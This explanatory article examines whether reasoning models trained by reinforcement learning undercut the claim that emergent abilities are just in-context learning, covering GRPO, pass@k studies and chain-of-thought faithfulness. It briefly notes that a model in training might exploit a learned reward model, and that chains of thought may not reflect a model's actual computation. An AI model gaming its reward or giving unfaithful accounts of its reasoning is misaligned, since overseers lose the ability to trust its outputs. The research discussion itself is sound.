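# Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning as a test of the in-context-learning account of emergent abilities

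## Emergent abilities, in-context learning and how reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, the working for a problem, before it answers. The training that sets these models apart is mostly reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. OpenAI announced the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024.

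In 2023 and 2024, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath argued, from experiments on the previous generation of models, that the "emergent abilities" of large language models could be explained by in-context learning, memory and linguistic skill. They concluded that such models cannot acquire new skills without explicit instruction, so a dangerous skill should not appear in one unexpectedly. Reasoning models now solve problems far harder than any in those experiments. Whether the earlier explanation can account for everything they do depends largely on what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already learned from trillions of words.

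### Text prediction and learning from the prompt

A language model is first trained to predict text. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and code are all public. The main part of their text-prediction training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training the larger model took about 56 days, of which about 47 were spent on text prediction and nine on all later stages.

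A base model is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer, since a list of questions is also plausible text. Users found that they could get round this by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, give this example: "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Both completed sums are one too high, and the base model they tried, Meta's LLaMA 3 70B, answers 12 rather than 11. It has applied an altered rule found only in the two examples. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the model stops applying the altered rule when given a fresh prompt.

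In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term familiar in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (weights). They typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples, but they also used the term for prompts with only instructions. The narrower sense matters here because the dispute is partly about whether a model uses the same mechanism to follow instructions alone as it does to follow examples. The model might learn a new task from the prompt or recognize a pattern from its training, and Brown and colleagues meant the term to cover both.

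### Emergent abilities

Larger models made better use of examples than smaller ones, and on some tasks the improvement came abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a definition that later researchers have debated. On three-digit arithmetic, for instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and scores rose above chance only with a Google model of 540 billion parameters.

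Emergent abilities alarmed people because nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from smaller models. If skill at arithmetic can appear unpredictably, so might skill at deception or at designing weapons, and the developer would find out only after building the larger model.

The definition refers only to model size, not to how the ability arises or whether the training covered the task, though Wei and colleagues did note that text prediction does not explicitly include the tasks they had in mind. They also acknowledged that scoring might exaggerate some of the jumps, because a test that accepts only an exact answer gives no credit for getting closer. They thought this was at best a partial explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks. In many of their cases, the testers had put examples in the prompt, so the measurements already involved in-context learning.

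### Instruction tuning, mid-training and distillation

Most people who use a language model today type a request without supplying examples. The model can respond because its developers have added instruction tuning, which is further training on a wide range of tasks phrased as instructions, each with a good response. Afterwards the model can often follow an instruction for a task that was not in the training set. One possible explanation is that it has gained new abilities. Bonial and colleagues prefer the explanation that a base model needs examples for guidance, and tuning lets the model get the same guidance from the instruction alone.

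Developers have also added a stage called mid-training before instruction tuning. It is still text prediction, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a similar working definition and notes that the term has no standard one. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", or step-by-step solutions to problems. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write many of these, some of them designed to exercise particular habits such as backtracking or evaluating one's own work. In a trial on an intermediate version of the data, the mix with instructions and traces scored 48.7 on mathematics, compared with 43.1 for a mix of the same size without them. *EngGPT2* (2026) likewise used public instruction sets and structured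 reasoning in its mid-training data.

A model that has just finished mid-training is still usually called a base model, because it has only been trained to predict text. But a base model from 2025 may have been trained on an enormous amount of worked reasoning before any reinforcement learning, including the false starts and corrections that people associate with reasoning models. When a study compares a base model with its reinforcement-trained successor, the base model may therefore have already learned from many examples of such reasoning.

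Distillation means training one model on text written by another, usually stronger, model. The Olmo traces are an example. A model trained this way can acquire the style and some of the skill of a reasoning model by imitation, without any trial and error of its own.

### From prompted reasoning to trained reasoning

Chains of thought began as a prompting technique. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) classes chain-of-thought prompting as a form of in-context learning. Each example in the prompt contains a question, the intermediate steps and the answer, and the model then writes out steps for a new question. If asked when a 95-minute train that leaves at 9:40 arrives, the model might write that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 9:40 is 10:40, and that the train therefore arrives at 11:15. The steps help because the model produces one token at a time and can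 use whatever it has already written. Adding "Let's think step by step" often has a similar effect, even without examples. Wei and colleagues counted the technique as emergent because, in the experiments they surveyed, it beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters.

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model then writes out long reasoning by default, and more of that reasoning ends in right answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier reinforcement learning on language models relied on a reward model, a second network that estimates how much a person would like a response. RLVR replaces the reward model with a simple check of whether the response is correct.

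In each round of training, the current model receives a batch of questions with known answers and writes several attempts at each, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses batches of 512 questions with 16 attempts each. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code against a set of tests, and assigns a reward, commonly 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. The process repeats with the updated model and the next batch, and the model is never shown a solution.

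How hard the algorithm pushes on each attempt depends on a number called the advantage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, the advantage compares an attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two larger positive advantages and the six smaller negative ones add up to zero. Other splits of the eight attempts give the following values.

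| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed. *OR Else* (2026) points out that some programs divide by seven instead of eight, which changes +1.73 to +1.62. Either way, a lone success among failures gets the biggest push, an effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes to the small standard deviation of lopsided groups.

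The top row of the table, where all eight attempts fail, matters most for what follows. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the term "silent group" when all attempts fail or all succeed. DAPO discards silent groups and samples more questions until the batch is full.

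Hard questions usually give no training signal because every attempt in the group fails. If a model has a one in a hundred chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the sixteenth power, or about 85%. At one chance in ten thousand, roughly one group in 600 contains a success, and at a chance of exactly zero, none does. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes fixed group sizes for steering training toward problems of middling difficulty and away from the edge of what the model can do. It varies the number of attempts instead, which helps when successes are rare but not when the model never succeeds.

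A second feature of the algorithm favors tokens that are already likely. To keep training stable, GRPO stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a cap in each round, commonly 1.2 times its old value. The cap has little effect on a token with a probability of 0.9, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The DAPO team raised the cap to 1.28 times for this reason, after seeing the model's attempts at some questions become nearly identical.

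The arithmetic implies only that a model learns nothing from a question about how to solve it while all its attempts fail. Reinforcement learning may still do more than amplify what the model already does, because training on easier questions changes the same weights that produce attempts at harder ones. The model may occasionally solve a problem in the third week that was out of reach in the first. How often that happens has to be determined by experiment, which is why so many studies have measured whether the untrained model ever succeeds when given a great many attempts (a measure known as pass@k).

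This basic form of GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which matters when reading the chains of thought. If an attempt happens to end correctly, a muddled or irrelevant step in it is reinforced as much as the step that led to the correct answer.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with results on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, averaged 12%. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI attributed the results to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but published few details and chose not to show users the raw chains.

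The details became public in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models with an account of how it had made them, later published in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, without instruction tuning it first. The team used rules to reward the model for a correct answer and for placing its working and answer between the right markers. They avoided a learned reward model because the model in training might find ways to exploit it. The team prompted the model to reason before answering but gave no advice on how to reason.

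Before this training, the model scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME. Afterwards it scored 71.0% according to the original paper and 77.9% according to the revised version. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and began to include passages where the model revisited earlier steps or tried another approach. Guo and colleagues stress that nobody had programmed these behaviors.

Nobody had kept them out of the training data either. Guo and colleagues, who trained the model, explain in the revised paper that the base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They add that the mathematics and code in the data exposed it to a great deal of worked reasoning, and that this exposure allows it to produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning can then pick out and improve.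 This account is considerably more modest than the paper's description of the model's "self-evolution".

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and tended to mix Chinese with English. The team built the second model, DeepSeek-R1, by first training the base model on thousands of long, readable chains of thought and then alternating reinforcement learning with further supervised training. R1 reached 79.8% on the same exam, so the extra stages improved readability and general usefulness more than mathematical skill.

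DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models by training them on its outputs, which worked better than applying reinforcement learning to them directly. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 72.6% on the AIME after distillation. A Qwen base model of the same size reached 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, and 50% with DAPO. Distilled models write long chains of thought, and researchers often treat them as reasoning models in experiments, but results from them are poor evidence about what reinforcement learning does.

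As of December 2026, the strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, are all reasoning models. Such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

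## The claim under test and what it predicts about reasoning models

Researchers at Darmstadt and Bath accepted that language models do well on many tests, but disputed that emergent reasoning was the explanation. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) first made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* Members of the group have since extended it to instruction-tuned models in general and then to reasoning models.

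### What would count as emergent

Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability by model size alone. Lu and colleagues add that the model must have had no explicit training on the task. In an online explainer for the paper, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a large set of labeled pairs to do natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the model then does very well, the training has worked, but nobody should conclude that the model can now solve logic puzzles. Wei, who is on the other side of the debate, also accepts this condition, and in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* he lists it among the reasons these abilities are notable.

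Lu and colleagues also set aside formal linguistic abilities, such as a command of grammar, and the recall of facts, both of which they regard as harmless. They were looking for functional abilities, such as common sense, social understanding and reasoning. They discount whatever a model does with worked examples in the prompt, because the examples seem to act like brief training, and success with them shows only that the model can follow them.

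Lu and colleagues do not count in-context learning as an emergent ability, because smaller models can already do a little of it and larger ones improve predictably. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists "Emergent abilities are in-context learning" among the definitions in use. Under that definition, the 2024 results describe emergence rather than explain it away.

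### The 2024 experiments

Lu and colleagues tested 20 models, ranging from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks in over 1,000 experiments. Earlier researchers had reported 14 of the tasks as emergent in GPT-3. The team chose seven more at random from the same collection, BIG-bench, and added GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Because base models respond poorly to questions, the team rewrote each question as a sentence to complete, ending in words such as "but the correct answer is". For most tasks, a program then picked the answer option closest in meaning to the model's output, so a loosely worded answer could still count as correct.

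The central measurement was the performance of davinci, the base version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt contained no examples.

| Davinci's result without examples | Number of tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above chance, and not predictable from smaller models | 2 | Nonsense-word grammar, Hindu knowledge |
| Less than 5% above chance, and not predictable | 2 | Misconceptions, Strategy QA |
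| Above chance, but predictable from smaller models | 9 | Including Social IQA, Commonsense QA and physical intuition |
| Not above chance | 9 | Including GSM8K, logical deduction and modified arithmetic |

The grammar task tests a formal ability and the Hindu knowledge task tests recall, so Lu and colleagues conclude that no functional ability had emerged. For the nine tasks in the third row, though, "not emergent" means that scores rose gradually with model size, not that the model failed.

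One member of the team also marked 50 outputs per task by hand and usually found the automatic score too high. On a task about whether an indirect reply means yes or no, the automatic score was 58% and the hand-marked score was 6%, while random guessing would score about 48%. A hand-marked score so far below chance suggests that most of the outputs weren't answers, which makes it hard to know what the test measured. Lu and colleagues judged that the models had generally understood what the tasks required.

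When prompts contain no examples, instruction-tuned models do much better than untuned ones, and the other main experiment tried to find out why. Tuning might unlock a real ability to reason, or it might give the model another way to use in-context learning. Lu and colleagues favor the second explanation and call it implicit in-context learning. In their explainer's example, a user asks for 920214 × 2939, and the tuned model behaves roughly as if the prompt had listed several solved multiplications before this one. They don't claim that the model constructs such a list, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

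The team compared two very different models to decide between the explanations. GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, received five examples of each task. Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters, received none and was too small to benefit from them anyway. The team argued that if tuning had created reasoning abilities, the two models should have succeeded on different tasks. They differed markedly on only five of 21. One of the five was Hindu knowledge, where the larger GPT-J could be expected to remember more. The team also compared Flan-T5-large with two tuned versions of GPT-3, each more than 200 times its size, and found that the results agreed on 16 of 22 tasks.

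This overlap is unlikely to be luck, since two unrelated models that each solved half the tasks would agree on 16 or more of the 21 only about 1% of the time. But differences in difficulty would also produce an overlap, because any two models tend to solve easy tasks and fail hard ones, whatever methods they use. The 16 agreements include tasks that neither model could do. To tell whether difficulty explains the overlap, the team would have needed tasks that suit in-context learning but not reasoning, or the reverse, and they did not select their tasks on that basis.

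The University of Bath (2024) described the paper's findings in stronger terms, saying in its press release that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and that as they grow they are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Iryna Gurevych, who led the project at Darmstadt, added that the results do not mean AI poses no threat. The experiments do not establish the press release's stronger claims. Lu and colleagues measured what finished models could do, not whether another kind of training could give them further skills. The forecast was also about larger models, whereas reasoning models came from a change in training method. Even the claim that models "cannot learn" is open to dispute, since *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026) argues that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense.

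### Instruction-tuned models and their base models

A year later, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) made a better-controlled comparison in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They tuned 90 models themselves, starting from LLaMA-2 and Mistral base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so they knew exactly which tasks the tuning had covered and could compare each tuned model with its own base model instead of an unrelated one. They gave the base models examples and the tuned models only instructions.

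The team then ranked the tasks by the base model's score and again by the tuned model's score, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation was statistically significant, and the pattern held across model families and sizes. On the BIG-bench tasks, which were unlike anything in the tuning data, the tuned models solved only those that the base models could also solve when given examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the pretraining text limits what a tuned model can do, much as it limits the base model, though the tuning tasks also have some influence.

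A rank correlation does not measure the size of any improvement. If a base model scores 10, 20 and 30 on three tasks and its tuned successor scores 60, 80 and 95, the correlation is perfect. The finding therefore means that the same tasks stay relatively hard, which can happen even when ability improves a lot. The BIG-bench comparison is more direct, but on those tasks every version performed about as well as the base model without examples, which was close to chance, so there was little success for either explanation to account for.

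The team also tested harder or less familiar versions of the questions. Both kinds of model did worse when the prompts were translated into Scottish Gaelic. They also did worse when the labels "Premise" and "Hypothesis" were replaced with "Input 1" and "Input 2", although the logic of the question stayed the same. Bigoulaeva and colleagues suspect that the usual labels help by connecting a question with similar text in the training data.

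The study also included SampleGen, a model that, like a reasoning model, writes text before answering. The team tuned it to respond to an instruction by writing its own examples of the task, with answers, before answering the actual question. They then gave these examples to the untuned base model to test whether they were useful on their own, and took the results as a sign that tuning had generalized to new tasks. SampleGen writes out the kind of context that implicit in-context learning is supposed to supply internally. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that they could not ensure that its answer depended on the examples it had written. It is similarly uncertain whether a reasoning model's answer depends on its chain of thought.

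### The extension to reasoning models

Bonial and colleagues turned these findings into a general account called context-directed extrapolation. The context determines which patterns the model draws from its training data, and the model extends those patterns to the problem at hand. The result looks like memorization when the training data contained nearly the same problem, and it can look like reasoning when the context picks out relevant patterns. When the context picks out the wrong patterns, or the data contained nothing suitable, the model makes something up.

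Bonial and colleagues describe the limits of this process using a distinction from educational theory between understanding and applying. A student who understands what a verb is can explain the idea and pick out familiar verbs. A linguist can apply such knowledge to work out the parts of speech in a language nobody has described. Bonial and colleagues argue that language models reach understanding, in this sense, but not application. Part of their evidence concerns repeated sequences. If a passage of random tokens contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, a language model will usually continue with B. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that models do this less well when the tokens are rare in the training data, whereas a fully general rule would work equally well on rare tokens.

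Bonial and colleagues devote two paragraphs to reasoning models and conclude that models such as o1 and R1 "do not fundamentally differ" from context-directed extrapolation. They point out that chains of thought are often unfaithful: they do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Models can reach right answers through wrong steps, and even incorrect chains can improve performance. They take this to suggest that the chain steers the model toward a solution without being a rational argument for it. They add that reasoning models, like their predecessors, hallucinate and fail to generalize.

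Doubts about faithfulness have grown since. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a growing body of research that questions whether the chains represent what happens inside the model, and quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who calls them "mumblings". But if a chain is unfaithful, the model's actual computation could still be either pattern selection or sound reasoning that the text fails to capture.

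Hallucination is even weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues hold that their findings apply to any model that hallucinates or needs careful prompting, which would include reasoning models. But a person can misremember a date and still reason correctly about algebra, so a model's tendency to invent facts does not show how it solves equations.

The failure to generalize is more relevant. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), for example, used 534 hand-checked inference problems to test models on the meanings that sentence patterns carry apart from their individual words. Models including o1 did significantly worse when patterns with identical grammar had different meanings. The account predicts this kind of weakness, but the test concerns language, and most reinforcement learning has gone into mathematics and code.

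Bonial and colleagues also misidentify the training method behind reasoning models as GDPO (group distributional preference optimization), whereas DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO. This error doesn't undermine their argument, which is based on how the chains behave. But they say only that the training "loosely uses reinforcement learning", and they do not consider what a model might learn from thousands of rounds of attempts at problems with checkable answers. The paper appears to be the group's most recent direct statement about reasoning models, and it explicitly excludes future methods and systems that act as agents.

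In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite verdict on the same model, calling R1 and similar models "a fundamental shift". The two verdicts can both be true if one is about how the model behaves and the other is about the mechanism that produces the behavior.

### What the 2024 test could miss

The models in the 2024 study are now old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the study tested the newer Falcon and LLaMA models on only four of the 22 tasks. The prompt format is a bigger problem, because a prompt that ends "but the correct answer is" leaves the model no room to work through the question before answering. This matters much more for a word problem with several steps than for a question about Hindu mythology.

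The largest GPT-3 models also had only one attempt at each question, at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose its most likely token every time. If a model would solve a problem on one random attempt in 20 but gets it wrong at temperature zero, this procedure records a failure. Lu and colleagues chose this setting to make their results reproducible, which was sensible for their purpose, but it hides the rare successes that reinforcement learning starts from.

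In their explainer, Lu and colleagues answer the complaint that the test did not let models write out their working. They argue that a request for step-by-step reasoning is itself a form of context, which helps the model find the patterns that in-context learning needs. If so, allowing chains of thought would reintroduce in-context learning, which the test was designed to exclude.

The reply is consistent, but it weakens the account when the model works out the steps without examples or advice, as R1-Zero did. If the text a model writes for itself also counts as context, no test of a reasoning model can exclude in-context learning, and nobody can repeat the 2024 experiment on the models that matter most. The account also loses one of its supporting arguments. Bonial and colleagues argue that in-context learning cannot lead to advanced reasoning because the user has to supply examples that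 already demonstrate the solution, but no user supplies the steps in a reasoning model's chain.

### What could still count against the account

R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME cannot refute the account, because the model had trained on mathematics problems and skill at a trained task does not count as emergent under the account. Bonial and colleagues make the same point about chess, arguing that a program trained to play it may beat every human without showing any general ability to reason. A defender can respond to any change in mathematics or programming scores by saying that the training targeted those subjects.

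How far that answer extends depends on what counts as "explicitly trained". Bonial and colleagues consider a model that learns to answer questions about social situations at work and can then answer questions about those at home. They call this generalization over a narrow domain and do not count it as emergence. This distinction is harder to apply to a model that trains on school competitions and then contributes to research mathematics. Bigoulaeva and colleagues based their boundaries on conventional groupings of language tasks, and they acknowledge that a different measure of similarity might give different groups.

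Reinforcement learning also makes it unclear what counts as "instruction". According to the Bath press release, models cannot master new skills "without explicit instruction". In RLVR, the reward specifies the goal but not the method, so if the model arrives at a method that was absent from its training text, one can argue either way about whether anyone taught it that method.

"Extrapolation" is flexible too, because Bonial and colleagues include patterns from later training among those a model can extend. An ability that reinforcement learning created could therefore still fit their description. They also hold that nobody can test for application without ruling out both memory and context-directed extrapolation. Without an independent limit on how far extrapolation can reach, every success will count as more extrapolation. To test the account, someone has to specify in advance what the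 model trained on, which tasks would count as distant, and what result would be surprising.

Researchers could also look inside the model. Berti and colleagues, following a proposal by the complexity scientist David Krakauer and others, would consider an ability convincingly emergent if a compact internal mechanism accounts for it. They ask whether the mechanism tracks the ability, whether intervening on the mechanism changes the behavior, and whether researchers can use it to predict the behavior without following individual weights. They report that most of the 137 abilities in one well-known catalogue have not been tested this way.

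Mechanisms may not divide neatly into pattern recognition and reasoning. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that text prediction alone can produce either, or something in between. The paper's training data had the structure of a de Bruijn graph, a network in which short sequences connect when the end of one overlaps the start of another. According to the paper, the more of this structure the data contain, the closer the model comes to step-by-step reasoning.

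### Three meanings of a new ability

People can mean different things when they ask whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They may mean that the base model never produces a solution. This is almost never literally true, because a language model ordinarily gives some probability to every possible token, and so to every possible text, including every correct proof. In practice, researchers choose a number of attempts and treat a solution as absent if it doesn't appear in them.

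They may instead mean that the base model succeeds too rarely to be useful. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, that probability becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The base model could already do every step, but only the trained model solves the problem often enough to be useful.

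Or they may mean an ability that cannot be broken down into skills the model already had. This meaning is the most demanding and the hardest to apply. The 2025 paper *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* distinguishes two ways of going beyond the training data: depth, where a problem needs a longer chain of operations than any in training, and breadth, where the same underlying structure appears in an unfamiliar setting. A model that trains on ten-step problems and then solves twenty-step ones has gained depth without learning a new operation. Mathematicians rarely use new operations in this sense either, since a formal proof consists entirely of standard inference steps. Requiring new operations would therefore not help to distinguish models from people.

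Bigoulaeva and colleagues seem to use the demanding meaning when they write that extrapolation cannot produce "truly novel inference steps". The Bath press release refers to acquiring skills, which suggests the practical meaning. Evidence that a model has only recombined familiar steps would therefore support the papers but leave the press release's claim in doubt. The practical meaning is also the one that matters for whether a model could do something dangerous.

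These distinctions lead to two readings of reinforcement learning. It may make the model more likely to use abilities the base model already had (elicitation), or it may give the model abilities the base model lacked (acquisition). The twenty-step example fits elicitation when judged by its steps and acquisition when judged by complete solutions, so a study's conclusion may depend on which it measures.

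Whether reinforcement learning elicits abilities the base model already has or adds new ones does not settle whether the in-context-learning account is correct. If a base model can already solve hard problems that nobody trained it to solve, its ability came from text prediction, which is close to what people originally meant by emergence. If reinforcement learning adds an ability by training on exactly that task, the result is consistent with the account, which does not rule out learning through explicit training.

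### Four predictions

If the training text limits what a model can do, and later training mostly helps the model to use it, then base models should already contain the solutions that reasoning models find. Enough attempts or a good enough prompt should bring them out. If the trained model reliably solved a problem that the base model never solved, defenders of the claim would have to credit reinforcement learning with new patterns. Finding the solutions in base models would not favor the claim over the rival theory, which also implies that they are there. In their explainer, Lu and colleagues describe the rival theory as one in which models have inherent reasoning abilities that tuning makes usable.

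The account also predicts that reasoning models will do badly on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base nine or block-stacking puzzles with the objects renamed. This prediction distinguishes the theories better, because a model that understands the general method should be able to apply it to these versions. People are also slower and less accurate in base nine, so a modest decline would show little, but a fall to near-zero accuracy would suggest that the model had never learned the method in a general form.

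A third prediction is that the chain of thought acts as context that selects known patterns. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) fits this prediction. It found that reasoning models make better use of worked examples than other models of similar size, and it suggests that the chain acts as an additional prior, guiding how the model interprets the examples. It is less clear whether *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) fits. Ordinary models in that study had trouble using what they had picked up from the prompt, whereas most of the leading reasoning models did reasonably well when given an explicit description of the underlying structure. The paper suggests that a written chain gives the model another way to encode and use such information. If the chain lets a model do what in-context learning alone does not, calling it more context leaves out this important effect.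 Altering or removing steps in the chain can help show whether the model depends on their content.

Finally, no skill should appear that the training did not target. This prediction is the most relevant to hidden dangerous abilities, and some observers thought the first reasoning models had already contradicted it. In a January 2025 post quoted by Turing Post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the strategies in these models' chains of thought "emergent", including the way a model "goes back and forth thinking to itself".

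At least one of these habits seems to come from the training text. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks how often models write "wait", a word that often introduces a second look at an earlier step. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, before any reinforcement learning. When developers applied reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model that hardly used the word, the rate stayed below 0.01. Yet that model's accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 35.8% to 76.4% with DAPO, and from 10.8% to 91.4% in another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which evidently measured the starting score differently. Because the models improved greatly without the word, tracing its origin does not explain the improvement. Showing that training never targeted a skill requires a similar search through all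 of the model's training data, which outsiders can do only if the developer publishes it, as Olmo 3's did.

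## Whether the base model already solves what the trained model solves

The in-context-learning account implies that a base model can already produce the solutions its reinforcement-trained successor finds, even if it does so rarely. The direct test is to give both models hundreds of attempts at each of the same problems. Several groups have done this since April 2025 and often find the same pattern in mathematics, but they disagree about what it means and whether it holds elsewhere.

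### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For that problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample. They draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

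1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With one success in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting p = 1/4 into the first formula would give about 44%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 1% of the time. After training, the model solves one problem 70% of the time and never solves the other.

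| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 35% |
| 8 | 8% | 50% |
| 64 | 47% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The curves for the base and trained models cross at 69 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but it no longer solves a problem that the base model could solve.

A run of failures does not prove that p is zero. In this example, the base model solves the problem 1% of the time, so it has a 7.6% chance of failing 256 times in a row. After 256 failures, a success rate of up to 1.2% is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level.

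### Base models overtake their trained versions

Most later papers respond to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University posted in April 2025 and revised that November. For mathematics, they compared each of four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion) with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on grade-school and competition problems. The six test sets ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME. They also tested programming and mathematics with diagrams, using starting models that had already had instruction tuning or distillation. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples.

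The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up and passed them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The DAPO model and another strong one, Oat-Zero, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the AIME but also lost their lead.

The lists of solved problems show the same thing. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one the starting model had missed. Training increased both the number of problems a model nearly always solved and the number it never solved, as in the two-problem example.

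Yue and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems, using six reinforcement learning algorithms, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
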